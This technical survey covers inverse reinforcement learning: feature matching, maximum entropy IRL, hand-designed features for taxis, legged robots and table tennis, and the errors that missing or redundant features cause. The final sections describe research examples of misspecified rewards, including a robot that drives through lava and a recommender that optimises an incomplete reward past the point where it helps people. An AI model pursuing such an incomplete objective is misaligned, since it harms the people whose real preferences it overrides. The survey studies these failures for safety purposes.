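In Brown and Niekum's driving experiment, comparing feature totals ranked a safe policy below one that tried to hit cars. The demonstration was 100 steps of driving that changed lanes at random but never hit anything. The three policies ranked against it were one that kept to the right lane and avoided other cars, one that ignored other cars, and one that tried to hit them. The largest gap in any single feature total, which gives the tightest worst-case bound, was 5.51 for the safe policy, 1.93 for the careless one and 4.11 for the one that tried to hit cars. The safe policy came last because it used the lanes so differently from the demonstration. Collisions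 barely affect the totals because they take up little time even for a terrible driver.

An apprentice that matches an expert's feature totals will do almost as well as the expert but, as Syed and Schapire put it, "also almost as badly". In their driving simulator, a bad expert drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars a second and left the road 8 times a second, and the projection method reproduced both rates exactly.

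Their alternative was to have the designer decide in advance whether each feature is good or bad. They scored "not in a collision", "on the road" and speed so that higher was always better, and allowed only non-negative weights. The learner then looks for the policy that does best relative to the expert under the least favourable weights. A policy that beats the expert on every feature is better whatever the weights are, so the learner can depart from a poor demonstration. With the bad expert, it drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. But if the designer does this for every feature, the learner can no longer beat the expert and goes back to imitation. The improvement therefore came from knowledge the designer had built into the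 features.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that matching feature totals is ambiguous. Many policies, and mixes of policies, can have the same totals, and Abbeel and Ng gave no reason to prefer one to another.

Suppose a commuter averages half a lane change per trip and can take three routes, which involve zero, one and two lane changes. The commuter might take the first two routes equally often, or take the first route on three-quarters of trips and the third on the rest. Both patterns average 0.5 lane changes per trip, as do infinitely many others.

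Ziebart and colleagues chose among them with the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and the principle is to pick the most spread-out distribution that agrees with the data, so as not to build in preferences for which there is no evidence. If the constraint is that the average feature totals match the expert's, that distribution always has the form

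P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z

where ζ is a trajectory, f(ζ) is the list of its feature totals, and Z is the sum of exp(w·f) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.7.

To find the weights, the learner maximises the probability of the demonstrations. The average log-probability of a demonstration is w·f̄ − log Z, where f̄ is the expert's average feature totals. The derivative of log Z with respect to w is the average feature totals under the model itself, so

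gradient = expert's feature totals − learner's feature totals

A feature's weight goes up when the expert's total for that feature is higher than the learner's, and goes down when it is lower. The process stops when the totals match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies.

In the commuter example, a weight of zero makes the three routes equally likely, with an average of one lane change. The gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Adding this to the weight lowers the learner's average to 0.68, and another step lowers it to 0.58. The weight settles at about −0.83, which gives the three routes probabilities of 62, 27 and 12 per cent.

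This distribution describes someone who dislikes lane changes but doesn't always avoid them. Researchers call such a person noisily rational, meaning that the better an option is, the more likely they are to choose it. A method that assumes a perfectly rational expert can't describe this commuter well. A perfectly rational person with any dislike of lane changes would never make one, so a single lapse would imply that the commuter doesn't care about lane changes at all.

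The size of the weights now matters too. Doubling the commuter's weight would raise the probability of the route without lane changes from 62 to 82 per cent. But we still can't tell a strong dislike of lane changes combined with careless choices from a mild dislike combined with careful ones, because both lead to the same probabilities.

Ramachandran and Amir modelled noisy rationality in a different way in 2007, before Ziebart and colleagues. Their method, Bayesian IRL, on which Brown and Niekum build, applies it to single actions. An action's probability is proportional to exp(c·Q), where Q is the long-run value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. The number c expresses confidence in the expert. With c = 0 the expert acts at random, and as c grows the expert approaches perfection. Someone has to choose c, and the choice affects the results. When Brown and Niekum's demonstrator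 acted at random 20 per cent of the time, values of c above 1 and up to 10 worked well, but with c = 50 the method treated mistakes as deliberate and often underestimated the loss.

The two models can assign different probabilities to paths even when all the paths are equally good. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths from A to B. One path is separate from the start, and the other two share their first stretch before splitting. Their model assigns each path a probability of one third. The action model assigns the separate path a half and the others a quarter each, because it splits the probability evenly at each fork. The action model's probabilities change on the way back from B to A, where the forks come in a different order.

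The number of trajectories a model must consider grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them all. They work backwards from the end to find the probability of each action in each state, then forwards from the start to find how often the learner visits each state. They calculate the feature totals from these visits.

They fitted the model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, describing each route by 22 features of its roads and turns, and tested it on 7,403 other trips. Its most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8 per cent of the distance. The action model reached 77.3 per cent, and maximum margin planning, which fits a reward that separates the demonstrated route from alternatives, reached 75.3 per cent. Predicting the fastest route, which requires no learning from drivers, reached 72.4 per cent. The differences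 are statistically significant but small compared with that baseline.

Noisy rationality also makes it possible to recover the weights themselves, which Abbeel and Ng could not guarantee. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this works if every change to the weights changes the expert's behaviour. The five lane features of the driving simulator fail this condition, because adding the same number to all five weights raises the reward of every state equally and so leaves behaviour unchanged. When the condition holds, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

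### Random transitions

The formula P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ))/Z is exact only if the environment is deterministic, meaning the driver's actions fully determine the trajectory. A road network is nearly deterministic, since turning left reliably leads to the street on the left. When outcomes are partly random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the formula by the probabilities of the transitions along the trajectory. They present this as an approximation that assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

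The approximation overvalues gambles. Suppose a driver can take a main road with a reward of 0, or a shortcut with a reward of +2 or −2, each with probability one half, so both routes have an expected reward of 0. The approximation weights the main road by e⁰ = 1 and the shortcut by the average of e² and e⁻², which is about 3.8. It therefore predicts that the driver takes the shortcut 79 per cent of the time, because e² is much further above 1 than e⁻² is below it.

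Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the definition of entropy. The entropy of whole trajectories includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the environment's contribution "bonus entropy". Ziebart's later method, maximum causal entropy IRL, counts only the randomness in the driver's choices, given what the driver knows at the time. It gives the main road and the shortcut a probability of one half each. In a deterministic environment the two methods are the same.

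In a deterministic environment, the weights that make the demonstrations most probable also produce a policy that matches the expert's measured totals. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this can fail in a random environment when the number of demonstrations is finite, because the measured totals then include the expert's luck. If an expert took the shortcut three times and happened to win every time, a learner that matches the totals tries to reproduce the winnings, while one that maximises the probability of the expert's choices does not. But in a random environment, maximising that probability is no longer guaranteed to be a convex problem, so the search can get stuck at a set of weights that isn't the best. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm for random environments can both make the best use of the data and run in a reasonable time.

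## Which features did researchers write by hand, and how did they choose them?

All of these guarantees assume the features are already chosen. In practice, researchers wrote them by hand, based on what they knew about the task and what their data happened to include, and often adjusted the list until the results looked right.

### Sorting roads into categories

For their taxi routes in Pittsburgh, Ziebart and colleagues sorted every stretch of road by type (from interstate to local road), speed and number of lanes. They also sorted the turns at junctions into straight, left, right, hard left and hard right. A route's 22 features are the miles it covers in each road category and the number of turns of each kind. With one weight per feature, they could score all of the more than 300,000 stretches of road on the map, including streets that no taxi had used.

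The weights are also easy to interpret. Ziebart and colleagues converted them to seconds by setting interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. Each stretch of road also adds a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds, which discourages routes made up of many short streets.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, give the exact categories for an extended version of the model. There are four for speed:

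| Speed category | Seconds per mile at its lowest speed | Seconds per mile at its highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 24 mph | – | 150 |
| 25–34 mph | 144 | 106 |
| 35–54 mph | 103 | 67 |
| Above 55 mph | 65 | – |

Each category has one weight, so the speed features add the same cost to a mile at 35 mph as to a mile at 54 mph, although the slower mile takes over 50 per cent longer. This difference matters a lot to a driver who only wants to save time, but no choice of the four weights can express it. The model can, however, learn a large difference between 34 and 35 mph, because a category boundary lies between them, even though the times for a mile differ by only about three seconds. Data from more trips wouldn't help, because roads with the same type, number of lanes and speed category have identical features. Moving the boundary from 35 to 45 mph would let the model distinguish 40 from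 50 mph, but it could no longer distinguish 30 from 40.

The designer could avoid setting boundaries between speed categories by using the speed itself as a feature. But then each extra mile per hour would change the reward for a mile by the same amount, so the model couldn't describe a driver who likes 40 mph roads best and dislikes both faster and slower ones. A separate indicator for each speed category can describe that driver.

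Ziebart and colleagues partly remedied this by giving every stretch of road its own additional feature. If taxi drivers often choose one 50 mph road over a nearby 40 mph road, these extra features can account for it. They don't help with roads that the drivers never had reason to consider.

To find out what else mattered, the researchers asked 21 students which route they would take on a familiar trip in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. Only six chose the same route every time. The taxi drivers rated possible influences from 1 to 5. Accidents came first with an average of 4.50, just ahead of construction, while time of day and sporting events both scored about 4.3 and weather came last with 3.62. The researchers then added features for accidents, congestion and closures, using a traffic service that updated every 15 minutes. They also made copies of the road features, each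 applying only at certain times, so that a mile of interstate in the morning rush hour has its own weight. They describe no features for weather or sporting events, even though the drivers rated sporting events almost as highly as time of day.

Adding the context features raised the share of turns that the model predicted correctly from 91.0 to 93.2 per cent. The full model's predicted routes overlapped with the actual ones for 82.6 per cent of the distance, compared with 78.8 per cent for the 22-feature version. But the researchers trained the full model on 80 per cent of the trips and the 22-feature version on only 20 per cent, so the added features may not account for all of this gain. They also warned that with enough context features the model could reproduce the recorded trips exactly and overfit, so they penalised large weights.

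### Choosing where to put a foot

Kolter, Abbeel and Ng had much less data. In 2007 they wanted LittleDog, a small four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, to cross terrain with obstacles nearly as tall as its legs. Kolter, Abbeel and Ng, in *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, score each possible foothold by features such as:

- the roughness and slope of the ground around the foot, at several different scales
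- the distance between the foothold and the desired position of the robot's centre
- the area of the triangle formed by the other three feet, and the radius of the largest circle that fits inside it

Lecture slides on Abbeel and Ng's method give a total of 25 features. Because the designers measured the ground at several scales, they didn't have to decide in advance how much of it matters. The weights could determine that. The radius of the triangle's inner circle adds information that the area doesn't, since a long, thin triangle can have a large area and still leave the robot close to tipping over.

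Because even an expert would struggle to specify every footstep across difficult ground, Kolter and colleagues marked one path for the robot's body across an easy board and pointed out a better foothold in 20 places where the robot had stepped badly. Each correction means the better foothold should have at least as high a reward as any other the foot could have reached, which is a linear inequality on the weights. The path gives more inequalities, because the planner for the body uses the same features, averaged over the ground near each foot. Collecting the path and corrections took about ten minutes.

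The robot then crossed a much harder board in 35 seconds. It took a roundabout route and needed 46 seconds when it learned from the footstep corrections alone, and it fell over when it learned from the path alone or not at all. Kolter and colleagues had previously spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand without significantly beating this result, so the weights were evidently much easier to learn than to set by hand. But the researchers had presumably also learned during those weeks which features were worth having, and the ten minutes don't include that time.

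Other researchers working with the same robot noted in *Learning locomotion over rough terrain using terrain templates* (2009) that designing features for complex foothold decisions takes significant effort. In *Fast, Robust Quadruped Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2010), Kalakrishnan, Buchli and colleagues described a controller that uses sample patches of ground instead. Each feature measures how similar the ground under a foothold is to one of the patches, and the learning algorithm keeps only a few of them. They still wrote features by hand for the robot's posture, including the radius of the circle inside the triangle, which is easier to define with a formula than a good patch of rocky ground.

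### Letting the data choose the sign

A designer also has to decide whether the learner may choose the sign of each weight. Syed and Schapire fixed the signs in advance. Training in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* has a similar effect because it multiplies each weight by a positive number, so a weight that starts as a cost remains a cost. This is reasonable for roads, since a road with a negative cost would reward a driver for circling on it forever. The model can still represent a preference for interstates, but only by giving an interstate mile a lower cost than other miles.

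Researchers sometimes split a feature in two so that each part can have its own weight. In 2015, Kuderer and colleagues fitted rewards to individual people's highway driving, using features for acceleration, jerk, lane position and distances to other cars. Andretta's *Learning cycling styles using experimental trajectory data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied a similar approach to cyclists, who rode a route in Delft in a cautious, a normal and an aggressive style. The reward had six features: speeding up, braking, travel time, riding faster than the desired speed, riding slower than it, and distance from the middle of the path. A single feature for the squared difference from the desired speed would penalize riding 3 km/h too fast as much as riding 3 km/h too slow. Separate features allow for a rider who minds one more than the other. The weights still can't correct a wrong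 desired speed, because it is built into both features.

Andretta found that the weights for cautious and aggressive riding differed statistically and formed separate clusters. Simulated rides were also closest to real rides in a given style when they used the weights learned from that style.

In table tennis, the learned sign was the opposite of what the designers' reasoning suggests. Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked where good players aim the ball. They considered having an algorithm build the features, as Levine and colleagues had proposed, but it would still have needed a list of relevant components. They also worried that it would miss complicated combinations and produce redundant features that dominated the result. So they wrote 20 features themselves:

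| Feature | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ball lands | 9 | closeness to the centre of each of nine zones |
| Direction of the ball | 2 | one angle for left or right, one for how flat it is |
| Edges of the table | 2 | closeness to the end and to the side |
| Ball speed | 1 | metres per second, rescaled |
| Smash | 1 | 1 if the ball is faster than 10 m/s, otherwise 0 |
| Distance from the opponent's racket hand | 2 | along and across the table |
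| Opponent's elbow | 1 | closeness of the ball's path to the elbow |
| Opponent's movement | 1 | whether the ball goes against it |
| Result | 1 | 1 for winning the rally, −1 for losing it |

The researchers set the smash threshold of 10 m/s empirically. With the threshold and ball-speed features together, the reward can rise or fall steadily with speed and jump once, at 10 m/s. It can peak at a medium speed only right at the threshold, so it can't describe a player who likes 7 m/s best. The researchers scaled most features to lie between 0 and 1, and those with a direction to lie between −1 and 1. Without such scaling, the size of a weight would depend on the units used, such as metres or centimetres, and readers couldn't compare weights.

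The elbow feature is exp(−d), where d is how far to the side of the elbow the ball would pass. It equals 1 when the ball heads straight for the elbow and shrinks towards 0 as the ball passes further away. Muelling and colleagues reasoned that a ball close to the body is harder to return, which would make this feature desirable. But the learned weight was negative, meaning that the best player avoided the elbow. This player did better by landing the ball far to the side of the opponent's racket. The evidence that the player avoided the elbow is thin, because the difference between this player and the others was statistically significant with one learning method (p = 0.03) but not with another (p = 0.06).

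The data came from eight players, one of whom played against the other seven. Only one of the seven beat him, winning 41 of 75 rallies, and the researchers treated this player as the expert. They looked for weights that gave the expert's play a higher reward than everyone else's, so they didn't need a model of how the game unfolds. The learned reward suggests that the expert played wide to the opponent's backhand, which drew him to one side, and then sent the ball the other way. Because there was only one expert and one opponent, the reward may be specific to beating that opponent.

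The researchers also kept the feature list manageable by choosing racket surfaces that prevented spin, which they had no way to measure. The player with the most years of experience lost, and the researchers suggest that he chose his shots less well without spin. One beginner scored almost as highly as the expert under the learned reward but lost his matches. He may have chosen the right shots and executed them badly, or the feature list may have lacked whatever distinguished the expert.

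### Single moments and whole movements

Most IRL methods calculate features at each moment and add them up, which can miss what people care about. If a robot arm is carrying a full cup of coffee, tilting it by 10 degrees for three moments and by 30 degrees for one moment both add up to 30, but only the second may spill the coffee. Squaring the tilt at each moment helps because the totals become 300 and 900, but nine moments at 10 degrees would still count as much as one at 30.

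Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, avoided this by describing whole movements. Their robot moved groceries across a checkout counter, and each movement had 75 features: 27 for the shape of the arm, 28 for how the object tilts and shakes, and 20 for the object's distance from surfaces and from its destination. One feature is the largest tilt in the entire movement. Most of the others have separate versions for the first, middle and last third, because a robot may need to be more careful while putting an object down. A planner can't build up the best movement one step at a time if the reward for a step depends on the rest of the movement, so Jain and colleagues generated many complete movements and ranked them.

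A second set of features describes pairs of objects. Each object has yes-or-no labels, such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. For every ordered pair of labels, four features record how far the carried object is from the other object in each of three directions, and whether it is directly above that object. Six labels therefore give 36 pairs and 144 features. A robot that learns not to carry liquids over electronics can apply this to a laptop it has never seen, if someone has labelled the laptop correctly.

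These features also have a distance threshold, so an object counts only if it lies below the carried one or within that distance of it. If a customer wants a knife to stay further from the flowers than the threshold, the pair features can't represent that preference, and corrections won't change this.

The robot learned its weights from users' corrections. A user could pick a better movement from a list, or take hold of the arm and shift it at one point. The robot then added the features of the improved movement to its weights and subtracted those of its original movement. Users did not have to demonstrate an ideal movement, which is difficult with an arm that has many joints. Jain and colleagues tested this on 16 checkout tasks and found that the robot learned quickly and applied the preferences it had learned to new tasks.

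*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) applied nearly the same rule while the arm was still moving. If a person pushes the arm away from themselves, the robot estimates the path they want and increases the weight on distance from the person. In a user study, people pushed the arm to keep a cup upright, to carry it closer to the table or to avoid passing over a laptop. They spent less effort and less time pushing than with an arm that returned to its original path after each push. Bajcsy and colleagues assumed that the relevant features were given, and told participants which behaviour to aim for. The study is therefore good evidence that pushes can set weights, but it did not test what happens when a person wants something that the features leave out.

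### Hand-written lists in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still write rewards as weighted sums of given features, as Shah and colleagues and Gammelli and colleagues both did in 2026. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner from the company Motional that also uses hand-written features. It controls a car's speed within its lane, and the car has driven more than 500 miles on public roads around Las Vegas. The planner scores possible movements in two stages. First, a search explores sequences of speeding up and slowing down, and rates them with a reward of ten hand-written terms. These cover jerk, acceleration, the speed limit, collisions, clearance and how closely the car stops behind an obstacle. The designers chose the weights themselves instead of learning them with IRL. The weights include 0.05 for squared jerk, 0.2 for squared acceleration, and 10 for collisions and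 for clearance.

This reward has many thresholds. The car earns a bonus for being within 0.5 metres per second of the speed limit. The clearance penalty applies only when the car ahead is closer than a set distance. Tomov and colleagues set this distance at 1 metre when they trained one component of the system and 2 metres when they evaluated the planner, so neither a 3-metre gap nor a 30-metre gap is penalised.

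The search passes 100 candidate movements to the second stage, where a neural network gives each one a score z. Tomov and colleagues trained this network with maximum entropy IRL on 1,360 hours of expert driving. The probability of choosing a movement is proportional to exp(z), as in the taxi model, but z is the network's output rather than a weighted sum of listed features. The network scores only these candidates, so the hand-written reward still limits what the car can do.

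Tomov and colleagues intended the search to handle safety and progress, and the network to handle comfort. They point out that dangerous situations are rare in recordings of human driving, which makes safety hard to learn from them. People brake gently thousands of times in 1,360 hours, but good drivers almost never crash, so there is little data for learning a collision weight.

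## What goes wrong when a feature is missing, redundant or never demonstrated?

Besides rare events such as collisions, several other problems can keep a learner from finding the right weights. A feature can be missing from the list, so closely tied to another that behaviour can't separate the two, or constant in every demonstration. In each case, the learner may fit the demonstrations well and still go wrong in other situations.

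### A missing feature

Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup of coffee to a table along two paths. A person's true reward function has weights of −1 on the path's length, −5 on the cup's total tilt and −2 on its total closeness to a laptop.

| Path | Length | Tilt | Closeness to laptop | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 0 | 3 | −10 |
| Long | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

The person guides the arm along the long path. If the robot's only features are length and tilt, the long path is at least as good as the short one when 6w ≥ 4w, where w is the weight on length, so w must be zero or more. A positive weight makes the robot take the longest path it can find, even in a room with no laptop, and a weight of zero gives it no reason to avoid a detour. The robot doesn't avoid laptops in either case, and if a path of length 7 passed right over one, a robot with a positive weight would choose that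 path over the person's.

More demonstrations change this error but don't remove it. Suppose the person takes the long path in every room with a laptop and the short path in every other room. Maximum entropy IRL then sets the length weight so that the long path's probability matches its frequency in the demonstrations. The weight is −0.55 if a quarter of the rooms had a laptop, 0 if half did, and +0.55 if three-quarters did. The person's preferences are the same in each case, so the learned weight partly measures how common laptops were.

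A learner that assumes a perfect expert would have more trouble if there were a third path, of length 8 and far from the laptop. A positive length weight favours the path of length 8 and a negative one favours the path of length 4, so the person's choice of 6 is optimal only if the weight is zero. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) prove a general version of this in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*. If the learner's features leave out part of the true reward, then, under a smoothness assumption about the feature expectations that policies can achieve, a truly optimal expert looks suboptimal under every non-zero reward that the learner can express.

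They measure what is left out with a number they call the teaching risk. When the learner has some of the true features and lacks the rest, the risk is the length of the vector of missing weights divided by the length of the full weight vector. In the coffee example, the full vector (−1, −5, −2) has length √30, or about 5.5, so the risk is 0.18 if the robot lacks the length feature, 0.37 if it lacks the laptop feature and 0.91 if it lacks tilt. If the true weights are scaled to length 1, a learner that exactly matches the expert's totals on the features it can see loses at most the risk times the distance between its full feature totals and the expert's. This sharpens the earlier bound for rewards that the features can't express, but calculating the risk requires knowing the true weights.

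Haug and colleagues illustrate the danger with a row of five squares whose rewards rise evenly from negative on the left to positive on the right. The learner can see only whether it is in the middle square. The expert heads right and moves back and forth between the two best squares. A learner that heads left and moves between the two worst squares spends just as much time in the middle, so it matches the expert exactly on the only feature it has. In tests on larger grids with 100 true features, learners with a lower teaching risk performed well more consistently. Many learners with a fairly high risk also did well, so the bound based on teaching risk is often too pessimistic.

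### Two features that always move together

Now suppose the robot has the laptop feature, but the laptop always sits in front of its owner. In every demonstration, the cup's closeness to the laptop equals its closeness to the owner. If both equal c, the two features contribute

w_laptop × c + w_owner × c = (w_laptop + w_owner) × c

to the reward. The demonstrations can reveal the sum of the two weights but not how it divides between them. If the sum is −2, any split of it fits equally well.

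The split starts to matter when the owner leaves the room and the laptop stays behind. The long path is still worth −6, but the value of the short path now depends on the split:

| Laptop weight | Owner weight | Value of short path | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −10 | long |
| −1 | −1 | −7 | long |
| 0 | −2 | −4 | short |

With the last pair of weights, the robot carries the coffee past the laptop. A learner that penalises the squares of the weights would choose the even split, which works here but gives closeness to the laptop only half its true weight. It would accept a short path with a closeness of 1.5, which it values at −5.5 instead of the true −7. A penalty on absolute values doesn't choose among the three splits, because the absolute values add up to 2 in each. A single demonstration with the laptop on its own can help, but repeating the demonstration in the same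 room doesn't.

Some redundancy is harder to notice. A designer might add a progress feature, equal to the distance to the table before each movement minus the distance after it. This varies from moment to moment, but without discounting its total is the starting distance minus the final distance. That total is the same for every path from the shelf to the table, so the feature's weight doesn't affect which path is best. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a general test for tasks that may also have safety constraints. Shifts like this one move reward between moments without changing behaviour. The reward is unique if the features can't express any non-zero combination of these shifts and the constraint costs.

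Watching people in more than one environment can help identify their reward. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) consider two experts who share a reward but act in different environments or discount the future differently. They give a condition on the transition probabilities and features under which the two experts' policies determine the reward, except possibly for a constant. The condition requires that no feature be a weighted sum of the others. They also prove that no number of experts is enough to recover an unrestricted reward when some variable evolves regardless of what anyone does. The weather is one such variable, so a driver's choice of route can't show whether they love sunshine.

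### A feature that never varies

The cup stays level on both original paths, so tilt doesn't affect the comparison between them. The person cares most about tilt, but would have made the same choice with a tilt weight of 0 or +5.

The learner's tilt weight must therefore come from somewhere other than the demonstration. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before it sees any data. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the demonstration leaves the distribution for the tilt weight unchanged. A learner that penalises large weights sets the tilt weight to zero. It would then choose a path of length 3 with a tilt of 2 over a level path of length 6, although their true rewards are −13 and −6.

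A feature that stays constant across demonstrations can still be informative. If the person could have shortened the path by tilting the cup and never did, that is good evidence that they wanted to avoid tilting it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses this idea to decide which features to ask people about. It treats a feature that varies little across demonstrations as one the person controlled, and a feature that varies widely as underspecified. Taken alone, this rule would wrongly count tilt as well specified in the two-path example, where the person had no tilted path to reject.

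Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, studied the same problem for hand-written rewards. In their example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt and doesn't consider that the robot might meet lava. If the robot takes her reward literally, it may drive through the lava, because the reward doesn't discourage it.

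Their method treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, much as IRL treats behaviour. It assumes that she was likely to write a reward that works well on the maps she had in mind:

P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true weights · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the list of feature totals the robot collects on the training maps when it follows the written reward, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. No training map has lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever she writes. The true lava weight is therefore always multiplied by zero, and Alice's reward provides no information about it. Even if she had written a lava weight of 0, the robot would remain as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

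To act on this uncertainty, the robot draws many sets of plausible weights and chooses the path with the best total score when each step is scored with the least favourable set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while 5 per cent of each test map was lava. With an indicator for each type of terrain, the robot reliably avoided lava. In a more realistic version, it had 50 raw measurements of each square and no lava indicator. It still avoided lava when the written reward was a weighted sum of these measurements, but did much worse when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

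The researchers also tested redundant features by giving the robot two terrain sensors whose readings always matched during training. Lava, however, registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The literal robot headed for squares that registered as the target on the sensor used in its reward. The cautious robot had no basis for favoring either sensor, so it went to a target that both sensors identified.

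A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method also requires the true reward to be close to something the features can express, and the experiment simulated Alice's mistakes instead of studying real designers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method by having designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and then combining the rewards. If one of those environments contains lava, the reward written for it gives the robot some evidence about lava.

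### Low rationality as a warning sign

All of these robots assume that some set of weights is right. When laptops were in half the rooms, the best weight on length was zero, so the person appeared to choose paths at random. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this apparent randomness to detect a missing feature.

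Bobu and colleagues model the person as noisily rational, with a number β that works like the confidence c in Bayesian IRL. The lower β is, the more random the person's choices. They estimate β along with the weights instead of fixing it in advance, and they restrict the weight vector to length 1 so that large weights can't stand in for a large β. If β is low for every possible set of weights, none of them explains the person's behavior well.

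Twelve people guided a robot arm that was carrying a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot had features for efficient movement, closeness to the table and closeness to the laptop. The researchers tried four cases:

- **Avoid the laptop.** The robot had this feature, and ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights.
- **Keep the cup away from your own body.** The robot lacked this feature, and β was low for all weights, as it should be.
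- **Keep the cup away from your body, from a different starting position.** Some people's paths now happened to avoid the laptop too. The robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop.
- **Keep the cup close to the table.** The robot had this feature, but its formula favoured dropping the cup to table height at once. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration gave no clear answer. All 12 together did.

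The test can therefore fail to detect a missing feature when a correlated one hides it, or give a false alarm when a feature's unnatural formula makes sensible people look erratic. Bobu and colleagues also note that a low β doesn't show whether the feature list is incomplete or the model of how people make mistakes is wrong.

They then applied the idea to people's pushes on a moving robot arm, where earlier work by Bajcsy and others had assumed that the robot already had every relevant feature. The robot compares each push with the gentlest push that would have changed its existing features by the same amount. If someone twists the cup upright, the cup may also end up slightly closer to the table. A much gentler downward push would have moved it that much closer, so the robot infers that the person probably wasn't trying to change the cup's distance from the table.

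In a study with 12 participants, the arm carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks the robot lacked the feature that participants had to correct. In these tasks, the version that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired movement (p = 0.001), and it did no worse when the robot had the right feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning. But when the feature was missing, estimating β only kept the robot from learning the wrong lesson, and the robot still didn't learn what participants wanted.

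### Information that only the expert had

Sometimes the expert saw something that the records leave out. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. Suppose 25 per cent of patients have low blood pressure, but the dataset doesn't record blood pressure. Ordinary IRL might infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. But the data are equally consistent with doctors who always chose correctly. Benac and colleagues assume that the experts were competent and ask how much missing information it would take to make their decisions look optimal.

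They first run ordinary IRL to find one reward for all patients, then freeze it and give each patient's record its own adjustments. Each adjustment raises or lowers the reward of one action in one region of the recorded data. A penalty keeps the adjustments few and small, and their total size measures how much information may be missing.

In simulated navigation tasks, where the researchers knew exactly what was missing, the total size rose with the number of hidden facts rather than the number of turns. It was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact determined whether the expert turned left or right, 1.1 when one fact governed two successive turns, and 2.7 when each of the two turns depended on its own hidden fact.

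They also studied real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, clinicians chose whether to give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither.

| What the learner could see | Decisions matched by ordinary IRL | Decisions matched with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
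| All 14 measurements and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

Adding measurements with little relevance to treatment hardly changed the size, while adding the full set more than halved it. This is good evidence that the measure responds to relevant information and not just to the number of variables. The higher match rates are less impressive, because the method had 30 regions and four actions, which allows up to 120 adjustments for each patient. The remaining 5.6 may reflect disagreements or mistakes among clinicians rather than missing information, because the method assumes that neither occurs and would count both as missing information.

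### What happens when a robot optimises an incomplete reward

A small omission may do little harm while the robot stays close to what the expert did. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when a robot pursues an incomplete reward as far as it can. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the robot's reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses some.

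They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The person values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16, and the system's reward includes only the first two. The system first raises revenue and engagement with spare resources, then takes resources from diversity and well-being. The person's total can reach 20, when all four attributes equal 5, but the system keeps going because its reward is still rising. It stops at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than the initial 16.

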